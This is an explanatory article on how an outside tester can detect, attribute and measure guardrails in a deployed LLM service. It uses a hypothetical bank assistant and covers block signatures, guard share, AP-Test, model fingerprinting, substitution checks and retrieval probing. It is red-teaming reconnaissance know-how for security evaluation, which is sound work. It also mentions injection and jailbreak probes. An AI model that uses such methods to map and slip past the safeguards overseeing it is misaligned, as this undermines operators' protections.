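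The three malicious sets give a rough idea of what the guardrail detects. If the injection probes differ from the baseline and the toxicity probes do not, the operator has probably configured the guardrail for injection. Comparing each set separately can also reveal a guardrail that pooling would miss. If a guardrail blocks eight of ten injection probes and nothing else, pooling all thirty malicious probes against the ten benign ones raises p from 0.0004 to 0.08. Separate comparisons mean more tests, which is another reason to correct for multiple testing.

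Three sets can't cover every subject, however. The bank's guardrail also has a category for fraud. If the bank had switched off every other category, all thirty malicious probes in the study's design might pass, and the tester would wrongly report an unguarded system. A tester who knows the bank's business would add a fourth set for fraud. More sets would still not reveal a guardrail in monitoring mode.

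### The experiment and its results

To test the method, Hackett and Garraghan built AI systems from nine guardrails, six blocking patterns and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which combine into 162 configurations. A blocking pattern is how a system presents a block to the user, such as an error code or an ordinary-looking reply. They also ran models with no guardrail as controls.

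The method detected the guardrail in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarms on the unguarded controls. HTTP signals alone revealed the guardrail in 67 per cent of configurations, because some blocking patterns left the HTTP details unchanged. A language model judge that read only the reply bodies detected it in 86 per cent, but also reported a guardrail in 33 per cent of the controls.

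The HTTP figure depends heavily on which patterns the researchers chose. It is exactly what would result if four of the six patterns showed in the HTTP details and two did not. A tester who works mostly with consumer apps may find visible codes much rarer. The figure is better read as a reason not to rely on status codes than as an estimate of how often they reveal a guardrail in practice.

The method also recovered all six of the expected block signatures. On 100 prompts it had not used before, these signatures separated guardrail blocks from model refusals with an average F1 of 98 per cent. F1 combines precision, the fraction of reported blocks that really were blocks, with recall, the fraction of real blocks that the method found. It is their harmonic mean:

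F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For instance, if 50 of 100 refusals are blocks and a signature identifies 48 of them without mislabelling any model refusal, precision is 100 per cent, recall is 96 per cent, and F1 is 98 per cent. Five of the nine guardrails reached 100 per cent. If the average gives each guardrail equal weight, the other four averaged about 95 or 96 per cent, though one could be much lower.

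F1 also depends on how common blocks are. Suppose a signature finds every block but mislabels 2 per cent of model refusals as blocks. If 50 of 100 refusals are blocks, it mislabels one model refusal and F1 is 99 per cent. If only five are blocks, it mislabels about two of the 95 model refusals and F1 falls to roughly 83 per cent. The same signature would therefore score lower on a production system whose model does most of the refusing.

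The content categories the method recovered broadly matched what the suppliers say their guardrails detect. The exception was a classifier described by its supplier as detecting prompt injection, which also reacted weakly to jailbreaks. Hackett and Garraghan attribute this to the overlap between the two kinds of content, which seems plausible because many jailbreaks also include an instruction to ignore earlier ones. Suppliers' descriptions are an imperfect standard for this comparison, though, because a product may detect more or less than its supplier intended.

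### How many unguarded controls?

The claim of no false alarms is hard to assess without the number of unguarded controls, which Hackett and Garraghan do not give in the account of the study they published through their company. The judge's false-alarm rate was 33 per cent, so if they ran fewer than 40 controls, the number must be a multiple of three. They could have run one control for each of the three models, with the judge wrong on one, but two errors in six or ten in thirty would also give 33 per cent.

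The number matters because a short run without false alarms is compatible with a high false-alarm rate. Let f be the true rate. The probability of seeing no false alarm in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f at which this probability drops to 0.05, since at any higher rate such a clean record would be less likely than that. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 for f gives

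f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Unguarded runs without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If there were three controls, the result can't rule out that the method wrongly reports a guardrail in three out of five unguarded systems, though there are no grounds to think the rate is anywhere near that high. If the true rate were 26 per cent and half of the systems a tester examines had guardrails, about one in five reported guardrails would not exist. Three controls also wouldn't show that the method produces fewer false alarms than the judge. Fisher's test gives p = 0.5 for no false alarms in three runs against one in three.

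A model on someone else's servers may also have a guardrail that the researchers did not install. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that one kind of encoded prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered a filter run by its developer, Anthropic. The filter returned empty replies to between 82 and 93 per cent of these prompts, whichever defence the researchers had installed, and even when they had installed none. A tester who saw this would be right to report a guardrail, but an experimenter who had installed none would record the report as a false alarm. The clean controls suggest that no such filter interfered noticeably with the prompts in this study. A better control would use a model that the researchers run themselves.

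The same bound applies to missed guardrails. If the 162 trials were independent, finding no misses would put the miss rate below about 2 per cent. But the trials overlap, because an input guardrail decides before the model receives anything, so changing the model behind it adds little evidence about whether the guardrail will block. If only the nine guardrails count as independent trials, the bound rises to 28 per cent. That figure seems fairer for a guardrail product outside the nine, although the six patterns do add evidence about how a block can appear.

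### Laboratory systems and interested authors

The researchers assembled the test systems, so they knew which guardrail each one contained and could score the method exactly. However, the test systems were less realistic than a production system. The researchers chose the blocking patterns themselves, so "recovered all six" means that the method found six patterns they had planted. In the bank's assistant, the developers' instructions also cause refusals, tool calls fail, and load varies through the day. The study's method also works from API replies, while the bank's app may show customers only the final text.

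Hackett and Garraghan are affiliated with Lancaster University and with Mindgard, which sells AI red teaming. In March 2026, about three and a half months before the preprint appeared, Mindgard (2026) announced a reconnaissance capability for its platform and described it as the industry's first. On 1 June, Salivio (2026) reported the launch of Mindgard's GuardBuster, a product that tests how guardrails hold up under attack. The company therefore gains if customers believe that outsiders can detect guardrails and that testing without reconnaissance is inadequate. This interest is no reason to reject the measurements, because a firm that sells such tests needs a method that works and probably knows more than most academics about how production systems behave.

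The paper is a preprint. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites the preprint's 98 per cent figure as evidence that an outsider can tell blocks from refusals, but does not repeat the experiment.

A client can do some of the checking. If the bank gives the tester the guardrail's log after the probing has finished, the two can check the log for the guardrail's verdict on every block that the signature identified. The bank could also run the procedure on a copy of the assistant with the guardrail switched off. If 59 runs (2,360 prompts) produced no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 5 per cent for that assistant only.

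## How much of the refusing the guardrail does

Detecting a guardrail shows that it blocks some requests, but the model behind it may refuse far more. Hackett and Garraghan warn security teams not to treat a generic refusal as evidence that their guardrails work. The split between the two determines what the bank gets for the fee it pays the guardrail supplier, and what it would risk by moving to a model that refuses less.

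The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how much the guardrail blocks, because the model declines some of the requests that the guardrail lets through. When the guardrail blocks less, the overall rate therefore falls by less than the guardrail's contribution does, and a bank that watches only this rate may not notice that its guardrail has almost stopped working.

### Calculating the guard share

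The guard share is the fraction of a system's refusals that the guardrail produced. With B blocks and M model refusals, it is

s = B / (B + M).

Haoyu Zhang and colleagues measured the guard share, the proportion of refusals that come from the guardrail, in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. In one of their tests, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refused another 34, so the guard share was 28 / 62, or 45 per cent. The guard share excludes the other 38 replies, which were not refusals, so it is higher than the block rate of 28 per cent.

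No response is counted as both a guardrail block and a model refusal, because a block replaces the model's reply. After counting the blocks, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge which of the remaining replies were refusals. An evaluator who has kept the replies from an old experiment can calculate the guardrail's share of the total this way without rerunning the experiment.

The count of model refusals is the less certain of the two. In 13 of the 34 refusals above, a second judge also found harmful content, because the model had declined and then partly complied. Without those 13, the guardrail produced 28 of 49 refusals, more than half. Zhang and colleagues report that the guardrail produces a minority of refusals in tests of this kind. That is true of this test only if the 13 responses that partly complied count as refusals.

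### One guardrail, three shares

The main experiment used one guardrail, a text classifier called WildGuard, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Anyone can run open-weight models on their own machines, so no developer's filter could interfere with the results. The attacks disguised each harmful request in one of two ways, giving four combinations of model and disguise with 100 prompts each. WildGuard either returned a fixed refusal or passed the request to the model unchanged.

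The researchers kept all of this the same and changed only what WildGuard received:

| What the guardrail received | Blocks per 100 prompts | Model refusals per 100 prompts | Guard share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request itself arrived through a channel the guardrail does not read | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
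| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 41 per cent comes from 30 blocks and 44 model refusals, and the 99 per cent from 98 blocks and about one refusal.

Only the first two rows can occur in a deployed system. A deployed guardrail never receives the plain request behind a disguised prompt, but an evaluator has it because the benchmark stores it alongside the attack. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to published code that uses a single field to supply the prompt to every stage of a defence, so the plain request can reach the defence unintentionally. They then examined four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. Some of these store prompts in a way that makes the mistake easy, but the researchers found no published figure that it had inflated.

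Attacks succeeded between 25 and 48 per cent of the time in the second row and 1 per cent of the time in the third. Both rows used the same detector, though a reader who saw only the success rates would probably credit the drop to a better one. A bank comparing suppliers' test results should therefore ask exactly what text each guardrail received.

The researchers devised this analysis after collecting the first data, which is usually a reason for some suspicion. They then registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations, and both held. When they collected the main results again, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 disguised requests per 100, compared with 33 to 45 model refusals.

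Even so, a share based on 62 refusals is imprecise. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95 per cent interval from about 33 to 57 per cent. The close agreement between the two models adds little support for the figure, because the model behind an input guardrail can't affect what the guardrail blocks.

### What reaches the guardrail

A guardrail checks only the input it receives. Zhang and colleagues tested this with undisguised harmful requests. When the requests arrived as text, WildGuard blocked all 100, and Llama Guard 3, a second text-only guardrail, blocked 81. Neither blocked any of the same requests when they arrived through a channel that the guardrails don't read.

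The two guardrails blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, which on its own would look like poor accuracy. The researchers therefore sent 200 harmless requests through the same channel, and the guardrails blocked none of those either. An inaccurate guardrail would still respond differently to some inputs, but these two allowed all 300, so their verdicts carried no information about the content.

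An operator can check for this kind of gap without staging an attack. The bank's engineers could list every way content enters the assistant, such as typed messages, attachments, retrieved documents and tool results, and confirm that the guardrail receives the content from each.

A model's own refusals can largely hide a gap in the guardrail's coverage, as two of the test systems show. Both used InternVL3 and received the requests through the channel that text-only guardrails miss. The first system's guardrail, GuardReasoner-VL, reads that channel, while the second system's guardrail was text-only. The judge classed 100 of 100 replies from the first system as refusals and 91 of 100 from the second. The guardrail produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second.

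A count of refusals would have rated the two systems nearly equal. With Pixtral, which declines far fewer such requests, attack success was 2 per cent under GuardReasoner-VL and about 60 per cent under the text-only guardrails, the same as with no guardrail. An operator using the text-only guardrails depends entirely on the model to refuse these requests, and may discover this only after replacing the model.

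### How mistakes distort the share

An evaluator who runs the guardrail can count its blocks exactly, while an outsider has to rely on the block signature. Zhang and colleagues point out that evaluators usually publish only the combined total of blocks and model refusals, though they could separate the two without extra effort.

The outsider makes two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate, TPR, is the fraction of real blocks that the tester recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the fraction of model refusals that the tester mistakes for blocks. If s is the true share, the tester will on average observe

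observed share = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 refusals from the bank's assistant, of which 450 are guardrail blocks and 550 are model refusals. If the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.3 (both invented figures), the tester correctly identifies 405 of the blocks but also counts 165 model refusals as blocks, for a total of 570. The tester therefore estimates the guardrail's share of refusals at 57 per cent when it is 45 per cent, and wrongly tells the bank that the guardrail does most of the refusing.

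The size and direction of the error depend on the true share:

| True guard share | Observed share (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 45% | 57% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 99% | 89% |

The mistakes pull every estimate towards 75 per cent. The error in the top row is the most dangerous, because a guardrail that blocks nothing appears to produce almost a third of the refusals.

A good signature makes much smaller errors. Hackett and Garraghan report an average F1 of 98 per cent. At that level, a true share of 45 per cent might appear as 43 per cent if all the mistakes were missed blocks, or 47 per cent if they were all model refusals mislabelled as blocks.

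### Correcting the estimate

A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

s = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, (0.57 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) gives 0.45 again.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) writes it in terms of sensitivity, which is the TPR, and specificity, which is one minus the FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. The evaluator estimates the error rates from a calibration set, which contains examples with known correct labels.

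The correction fails when TPR equals FPR, because it divides by zero. A tester who labels 40 per cent of blocks and 40 per cent of model refusals as blocks will observe a share of 40 per cent, whatever the true share is. When the rates are close but not equal, the formula gives an answer, but a small error in the observed share causes a large error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the uncertainty can then grow sharply. Further correction can't fix this, so the tester needs a signature that separates blocks from model refusals more reliably.

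The correction can also produce impossible answers. If the observed share is 20 per cent and the rates are still 0.9 and 0.3, the corrected share is −17 per cent. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the observation. With only twenty or thirty refusals, it could also be due to chance. Reporting the result as zero would hide the problem, so the tester should first check whether the rates are right.

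Testers can easily forget that the error rates in the formula are themselves estimates. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) illustrates how much this can matter with a Spanish survey of more than 61,000 people, about 5 per cent of whom tested positive for past COVID-19 infection. The test's estimated specificity was 100 per cent, but the interval extended down to 96.5 per cent. With the survey's sensitivity of 82.1 per cent, the corrected prevalence is 6.1 per cent if specificity is 100 per cent and 1.9 per cent if it is 96.5 per cent, a gap that surveying more people would not have narrowed.

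A tester at the bank would have far less data. Suppose the tester observes a share of 57 per cent among 100 refusals. If the error rates were known exactly, the corrected share would be 45 per cent, give or take 16 points at 95 per cent confidence. If the tester had estimated the rates from 30 known blocks and 30 known model refusals, the margin would widen to about 24 points under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula. The true share could then be anywhere from about 21 to 69 per cent, so the tester couldn't tell which component does most of the refusing.

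The calibration examples also have to come from the bank's own assistant. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that carry over to the population under study, and rates from another company's assistant may not carry over. For example, if the bank's developers have told the model to decline in the guardrail's exact words, a signature that worked well elsewhere will produce many more false positives. Part of the bank's guardrail log would be enough for calibration, and the full log would make the estimate unnecessary.

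### Refusals emitted and harm prevented

Even an exact guard share doesn't measure how much harm the guardrail prevents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the share only shows how a system's refusals divide between the guardrail and the model. Some of the requests that a guardrail blocks would not have produced harmful output from the model anyway.

The guardrail's share of refusals also depends on which component acts first. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the model alone would decline 60 and the guardrail would block 80, with 50 in both groups. If the guardrail checks inputs, it blocks 80 requests and the model declines 10 of the remaining 20, so the guardrail's share is 89 per cent. If it instead checks outputs, blocking answers to the same requests but letting the model's refusals through, the model declines 60 requests first and the guardrail blocks 30 of the 40 answers,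 so its share is 33 per cent. Either way, the system refuses 90 requests, 30 more than the model would alone.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails separately from any particular system in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They collected models' answers, passed them to several guardrails and scored the verdicts by F1. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they tested. These F1 scores can help a bank choose a guardrail, but they do not predict what share of the bank's refusals will come from it, because that also depends on the bank's model and the order of the layers.

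To measure harm prevented, an evaluator has to send the same prompts to the system with the guardrail and without it. Zhang and colleagues did this and compared attack success, the percentage of requests that led to a reply judged harmful:

| Guardrail and requests | Model | Blocks per 100 | Guard share | Attack success without guardrail | Attack success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
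| GuardReasoner-VL, channel that text-only guardrails miss | InternVL3 | 99 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, channel that text-only guardrails miss | Pixtral | 98 | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, plain text | InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3, plain text | Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| WildGuard, disguised text | InternVL3 | 28 | 45% | 57% | 48% |
| WildGuard, disguised text | Pixtral | 28 | 44% | 60% | 44% |

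GuardReasoner-VL produced nearly all the refusals with both models, but it reduced attack success by 58 points with Pixtral and only 8 with InternVL3, because few attacks on InternVL3 succeeded even without it. With InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests and produced 84 per cent of the refusals, but attack success was 5 per cent with or without it.

WildGuard's 28 blocks with InternVL3 reduced attack success by only 9 points, which was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the blocks therefore made no net difference to the number of harmful replies. A bank should know if the guardrail it is buying duplicates the model's refusals, but such a guardrail is still useful. It offers protection if the model changes, as the results with Pixtral suggest, and it saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

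Comparing runs with and without a guardrail can also mislead. InternVL3 without a guardrail declined 75 of 100 requests sent through the channel that text-only guardrails miss, but it declined 91 behind a text-only guardrail that blocked nothing. A guardrail that passes every request on unchanged can't have caused the increase, so it presumably came from differences between the runs or from how the judge classed the replies. Attack success barely changed, so it is the safer measure here. Running both setups on the same day and scoring them with the same judge would remove some of the doubt.

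An outsider can't make this comparison, because it requires the operator's permission to switch the guardrail off. The operator should also include harmless requests, since a guardrail that blocked everything would have a share of 100 per cent and reduce attack success to zero. In the same study, WildGuard blocked 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen for the benchmark because they look suspicious. The customer's question about what would make the bank hold her next transfer could easily belong to the second group.

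## Identifying the guardrail, the model and the data sources

Two guardrails with the same guard share may block different questions, so the tester still needs to find out which guardrail the bank uses and which model it protects. The tester also wants to know whether the assistant looks up answers in the bank's documents, since some may contain information customers shouldn't see.

### Which guardrail

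*Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called AP-Test, which appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026. The tester starts with one candidate guardrail and a set of probes made for it. The test then scores how closely the system's refusals match what the candidate would do.

Many guardrails are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe. Their developers use different training data and lists of risks, so the guardrails sometimes disagree about the same harmless text. AP-Test uses these disagreements to identify a guardrail. The tester uses a copy of the candidate guardrail to search for inputs that the candidate wrongly flags as unsafe but other guardrails and models would pass. If the bank's assistant refuses these inputs, it probably contains the candidate. A plainly harmful request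 would not help identify the guardrail, because any guardrail should block it.

A guardrail's output gives the tester very little information for identifying it. A language model's free-text answer has thousands of features that might distinguish it from another model's, while a guardrail returns little more than a verdict of safe or unsafe, and the user sees only whether the system refused. A single refusal is therefore almost no evidence of which guardrail is in use. Yang and colleagues used 50 probes per candidate, each based on a simple, harmless question.

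The guardrail's position also affects how the tester can probe it. The tester can send probes straight to an input guardrail, but an output guardrail checks only the model's reply, so the model has to reproduce the probe in its answer. If the model copies the probe inaccurately, the guardrail checks different text from what the tester intended.

### The match score

Yang and colleagues calculate the match score as

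match score = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ,

where r is the fraction of probes that the system refuses and r_t is the fraction that the candidate flags when the tester runs it alone. They set λ to 2 and report a match when the score is above 0.5. If the candidate flags 45 of its 50 probes, r_t is 0.9 and the scores are:

| Probes refused by the system | r | Match score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.44 | No match |
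| 31 of 50 | 0.62 | 0.47 | No match |
| 32 of 50 | 0.64 | 0.51 | Match |
| 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Match |
| 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Match |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Match |

Squaring the ratio makes the test stricter: the number of probes the system refuses must be at least 71 per cent of the number the candidate flags, rather than 50 per cent.

The last row of the table shows a weakness. A system that refuses everything scores 1 for every candidate, whether or not it has a guardrail. The bank's assistant could come close to this, because its instructions limit it to banking and the model may decline simple questions about anything else. All four candidates that Yang and colleagues tested would then appear to match.

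The tester therefore needs a benign baseline, and the obvious one is the same 50 questions in their ordinary form. Suppose the assistant refuses a fraction b of these. If its ordinary refusals and the guardrail's blocks are independent, the refusal rate for the probes is r = b + (1 − b)g, where g is the rate due to the guardrail. Rearranging gives

g = (r − b) / (1 − b).

With r = 0.7 and b = 0.4, g is 0.5. Using g in place of r, with r_t still at 0.9, lowers the match score from 0.60 to 0.31, so there is no longer a match. A better solution for the bank is to base the probes on banking questions, so that b is close to zero. If the tester already has a block signature for the assistant, counting only refusals with that signature would also exclude most of the model's own refusals.

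### AP-Test on known systems

The four candidates were WildGuard and three versions of Llama Guard. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues built one test system without a guardrail and ten that each had a different guardrail. Their accuracy was 1.00 for every candidate, whether the guardrails checked inputs or outputs.

Accuracy overstates how well the test performs here, because the right answer is usually "no match". Four candidates and 11 systems make 44 pairings for each model. Only six should match, including two with Aegis guardrails, which NVIDIA developed from Llama Guard. A test that never reported a match would therefore be right 86 per cent of the time.

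The scores are more convincing. In the input test with Llama 3.1, WildGuard's probes scored 1.00 on the system that contained WildGuard and at most 0.05 on any other. Related products were harder to separate. In the output test, the probes for Llama Guard 2 scored 0.44 on a system with Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard 2 flagged all 50 of its own probes, that score corresponds to 33 refusals, and three more would have produced a false match.

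Yang and colleagues also tested how much identification depends on choosing inputs that other guardrails pass. When they dropped this requirement for Llama Guard 3, a system containing only WildGuard refused 86 per cent of the probes. Llama Guard 3's own rate was 98 per cent, so the match score would be 0.77 and the tester would mistake WildGuard for Llama Guard 3.

Identification accuracy was again 1.00 when the researchers combined guardrails. They built 36 systems from every pairing of an input and an output guardrail, choosing from five products or none in each position. All 36 used the same model, Llama 3.1.

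The two Aegis guardrails scored 1.00 and 0.81 on Llama Guard's probes in the input test. Yang and colleagues count these matches as correct because they set out to identify a guardrail or anything derived from it. A tester therefore can't tell from a match exactly which guardrail is running. If the bank had trained Llama Guard further on its own fraud cases, AP-Test might well report Llama Guard, but a tester who then studied the public version would learn little about how the bank's version treats fraud.

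The study excludes rule-based filters as candidates, along with general-purpose models that an operator has instructed to act as moderators. Yang and colleagues describe identifying a fully proprietary guardrail as a separate and harder problem. They justify their focus on open products by citing the products' popularity, such as Llama Guard 3's 335,571 downloads in March 2025. Downloads are a poor guide to what banks use, since researchers download these models too. The invented bank rents its guardrail from a company, and if that company doesn't publish a copy, the tester has nothing to build the probes from.

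### Which model

MITRE's *Discover AI Model Family* covers only the general type of model, whereas fingerprinting aims to identify the exact version. The tester sends the model chosen questions, compares its answers with those of known models, and identifies the closest match.

Asking the assistant which model it uses is unreliable. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a few models could name themselves, and these usually gave the family without the version. Others gave the wrong name, often because their developers had trained them on another model's output. For example, SOLAR and OpenChat identified themselves as OpenAI models, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4. An operator can also put a false name in the system instructions.

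A wrong name can still be useful evidence if a model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions with two properties, which they express with a distance d between answers:

- The average of d(answer from model v, answer from model w), over pairs of different models, should be large.
- The average of d(answer from v in setup s, answer from v in setup s′), over pairs of setups for the same model, should be small.

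A setup here means the system instructions, the randomness settings and any surrounding software. A question about today's weather might lack the second property, because a bank's assistant would decline to answer it and a general assistant would answer.

From a pool of about 50 questions, the researchers selected eight that worked well together. Some are about details of the model's training. Others are requests that most models decline, which are useful because models word their refusals differently. A question that does poorly alone may still help if it separates two models that the other questions don't. A small classifier then compares the answers with examples from simulated applications. With eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

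Those models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers tested only applications they had simulated, because they did not want to test other people's services without permission.

### Fingerprinting a service with its own instructions

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested fingerprinting on more recent models with the longer instructions typical of real services. They combined 12 target models with 18 sets of instructions, for assistants in areas such as shopping, medicine and programming. This made 216 cases. The table shows how often each method ranked the right model first:

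| Method | Reference answers collected with one general instruction | Reference answers collected with the other services' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 57.4% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| AdaptPrint | 80.6% | 87.0% |

The columns also differ in the number of candidates AdaptPrint chose from, which was 27 in the first and 12 in the second. AdaptPrint used the same single general instruction in both.

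LLMmap's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 36.6 per cent in the first column, but that column is a harsh test because Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to learn from many different setups, and a reference library with one general instruction removes that advantage. The 57.4 per cent in the second column is probably a fairer estimate. Even at that rate, a tester who used LLMmap on such a service would be wrong more than two times in five. Li and colleagues also chose the services and were comparing their own method with its competitors.

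Their method starts from the service's replies instead of a fixed list of questions. The tester asks the service an ordinary question about its subject and puts the same question to every candidate model. Each candidate also continues the first part of the service's reply, and the tester compares the continuation with the original. Finally, the tester asks a follow-up question based on the first reply. The service's reply already reflects its hidden instructions, so giving candidates that text makes up for some of what the tester doesn't know.

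Li and colleagues checked the idea on four models by measuring the probability each model assigned to its own answers and to the others' answers. Each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own.

AdaptPrint compares two replies by averaging a measure of similar meaning with a measure of shared phrases, then combines the results across comparisons. The phrase measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences that occur in both replies divided by the number that occur in either. This penalises long replies, because their extra phrases increase the denominator. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 writes long answers and was the only target AdaptPrint identified in fewer than 10 of 18 cases. A measure that ignored the extra length raised the number of correct identifications for MiMo-V2.5 to 13, but applying it to every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4 per cent.

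Asking one question identified the right model in 56 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the question, and asking three raised this to the 80.6 per cent in the table. Each question requires two messages to the service, so the full procedure takes six, few enough to pass for an ordinary conversation.

Guardrails can also block fingerprinting questions. Li and colleagues ran LLMmap's eight questions through a prompt-injection detector, which flagged three, and a jailbreak detector, which flagged four. They then used an off-topic filter to check the questions against each of the 18 services. It rejected LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 checks and AdaptPrint's in only 3 of 54. A tester at the bank who used LLMmap might therefore have most questions blocked, and the classifier would be comparing the guardrail's fixed refusal message with the answers of 42 models.

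Li and colleagues also tried AdaptPrint on a public chatbot for Python programmers on Poe, a platform that hosts chatbots. They chose a chatbot whose operator discloses the model, GPT-4o mini, so that they could check the result. AdaptPrint identified the model correctly. This single test shows that the method can work on a live service, but not how often it does.

### Altered and substituted models

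The bank's model may differ from every public version, because developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for reasoning and one for medicine, at six randomness settings each. AdaptPrint ranked the original model first in 8 of the 12 cases and in the top five in 11. Two models are thin evidence about fine-tuning in general, and more extensive training could move the answers further from the original's.

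*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a target derives from a particular source model. The method slightly alters each question put to both models and measures how each model's replies change, relative to that model's average change. It then compares the two models' results for each alteration. This could help identify a fine-tuned model whose answers look different from the original's but still shift in similar ways. Han and colleagues report that, on the LeaFBench benchmark, SetPrint consistently outperformed other black-box methods that need no training.

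Fingerprinting is also less reliable when different models answer different messages. Some services route easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. AdaptPrint assumes that the same model answers throughout, although Li and colleagues expect that two consecutive questions on one topic will often reach the same model.

Model suppliers may also substitute a model without telling their customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways to detect this when the supplier makes detection difficult, for example by substituting at random or disclosing less information. It also covers quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. A quantised model supplied under the original's name may behave slightly differently.

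In these cases the tester already has a model name and wants to know whether it is correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* treats this as a two-sample problem. The user collects replies from the service and from a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method named the right model in only 7.5 per cent of cases because it often gave several models the same score. That comparison required choosing among 27 candidates, which the method was not designed to do, so the result is weak evidence of how well it checks a supplier's claim.

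Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a supplier diverts 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) that all six messages in a short fingerprinting session reach the advertised model, in which case the session would reveal nothing unusual.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this by looking for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This is difficult because honest suppliers run the same model with different settings, so their replies differ too. The researchers collected 143,955 responses, including replies from 26 honest services that offered one of two open-weight models. The test wrongly flagged an honest service at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test had at least a 69 per cent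 chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings.

These rates are good for such a subtle change, but one test isn't enough to justify an accusation. Suppose ten out of 100 suppliers divert a tenth of their requests. At the rates above, the test would catch about seven of them and could wrongly flag up to six of the 90 honest ones. The hypothetical bank should repeat the test before complaining to its supplier.

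### Whether the assistant looks things up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a service searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. At the bank, these documents might include fee schedules, product terms and staff guidance. They matter to a tester because the customer neither writes nor sees them, and a search may return a passage meant only for staff.

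An outsider can see only the replies of the bank's assistant, not its documents or search software. The basic evidence for retrieval is an answer that the model could not have learned in training. Suppose the bank raised its fee for foreign card payments last Tuesday, and the assistant gives the new fee. The model's training ended months ago, so the new fee must have come from another source.

The assistant may have retrieved the fee from a database of documents, but it may also have called the payments system or searched the web, or the bank's developers may have written the fee into the system instructions. The tester can narrow the possibilities by asking about many minor details from different documents. Correct answers would suggest retrieval, because the instructions could easily include a short list of fees but are less likely to include the small print of forty products. Replies that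 quote long passages word for word would also suggest retrieval. Neither observation is conclusive, because some models accept very long instructions and a tool may return whole documents.

Failing to find retrieval is even weaker evidence. The service may search only when a question seems to need it, or the collection may contain nothing on the subjects the tester asked about. The service may also restrict documents by user. If only branch staff can retrieve the fraud guidance, a tester with a customer's account will get the same answers as if the guidance weren't there.

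The bank can find out whether the assistant retrieves documents from the collection by adding a harmless one that contains an invented fact, such as the name of a branch cat. If the assistant can then name the cat, it retrieved the document. The bank can also test the permissions by marking the document for staff only.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

Tests that identify guardrails and models compare a system only with candidates the tester chose in advance. Pasquini and colleagues call this closed-set identification when the method assumes that the right model is among the candidates. The published accuracy then applies only to models on the list.

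Suppose a tester examines 100 services, and the right model is on the tester's list for 60 of them. A method that is right 80 per cent of the time on listed models identifies 48 of those 60 correctly. If it must always give a name, it gets the other 52 services wrong, including all 40 whose models aren't on the list, so its overall accuracy is 48 per cent.

The remedy is to allow the result "none of these". Li and colleagues accept the closest model only if its similarity score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin τ:

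highest score − second-highest score ≥ τ.

To test the rule, they removed the correct model from the list and counted how often the method still accepted another. A larger τ rejected more of these wrong names, but also more correct ones when the right model was on the list. They found a reasonable balance at 0.01 and 0.0125. The right margin could differ for another list or kind of service.

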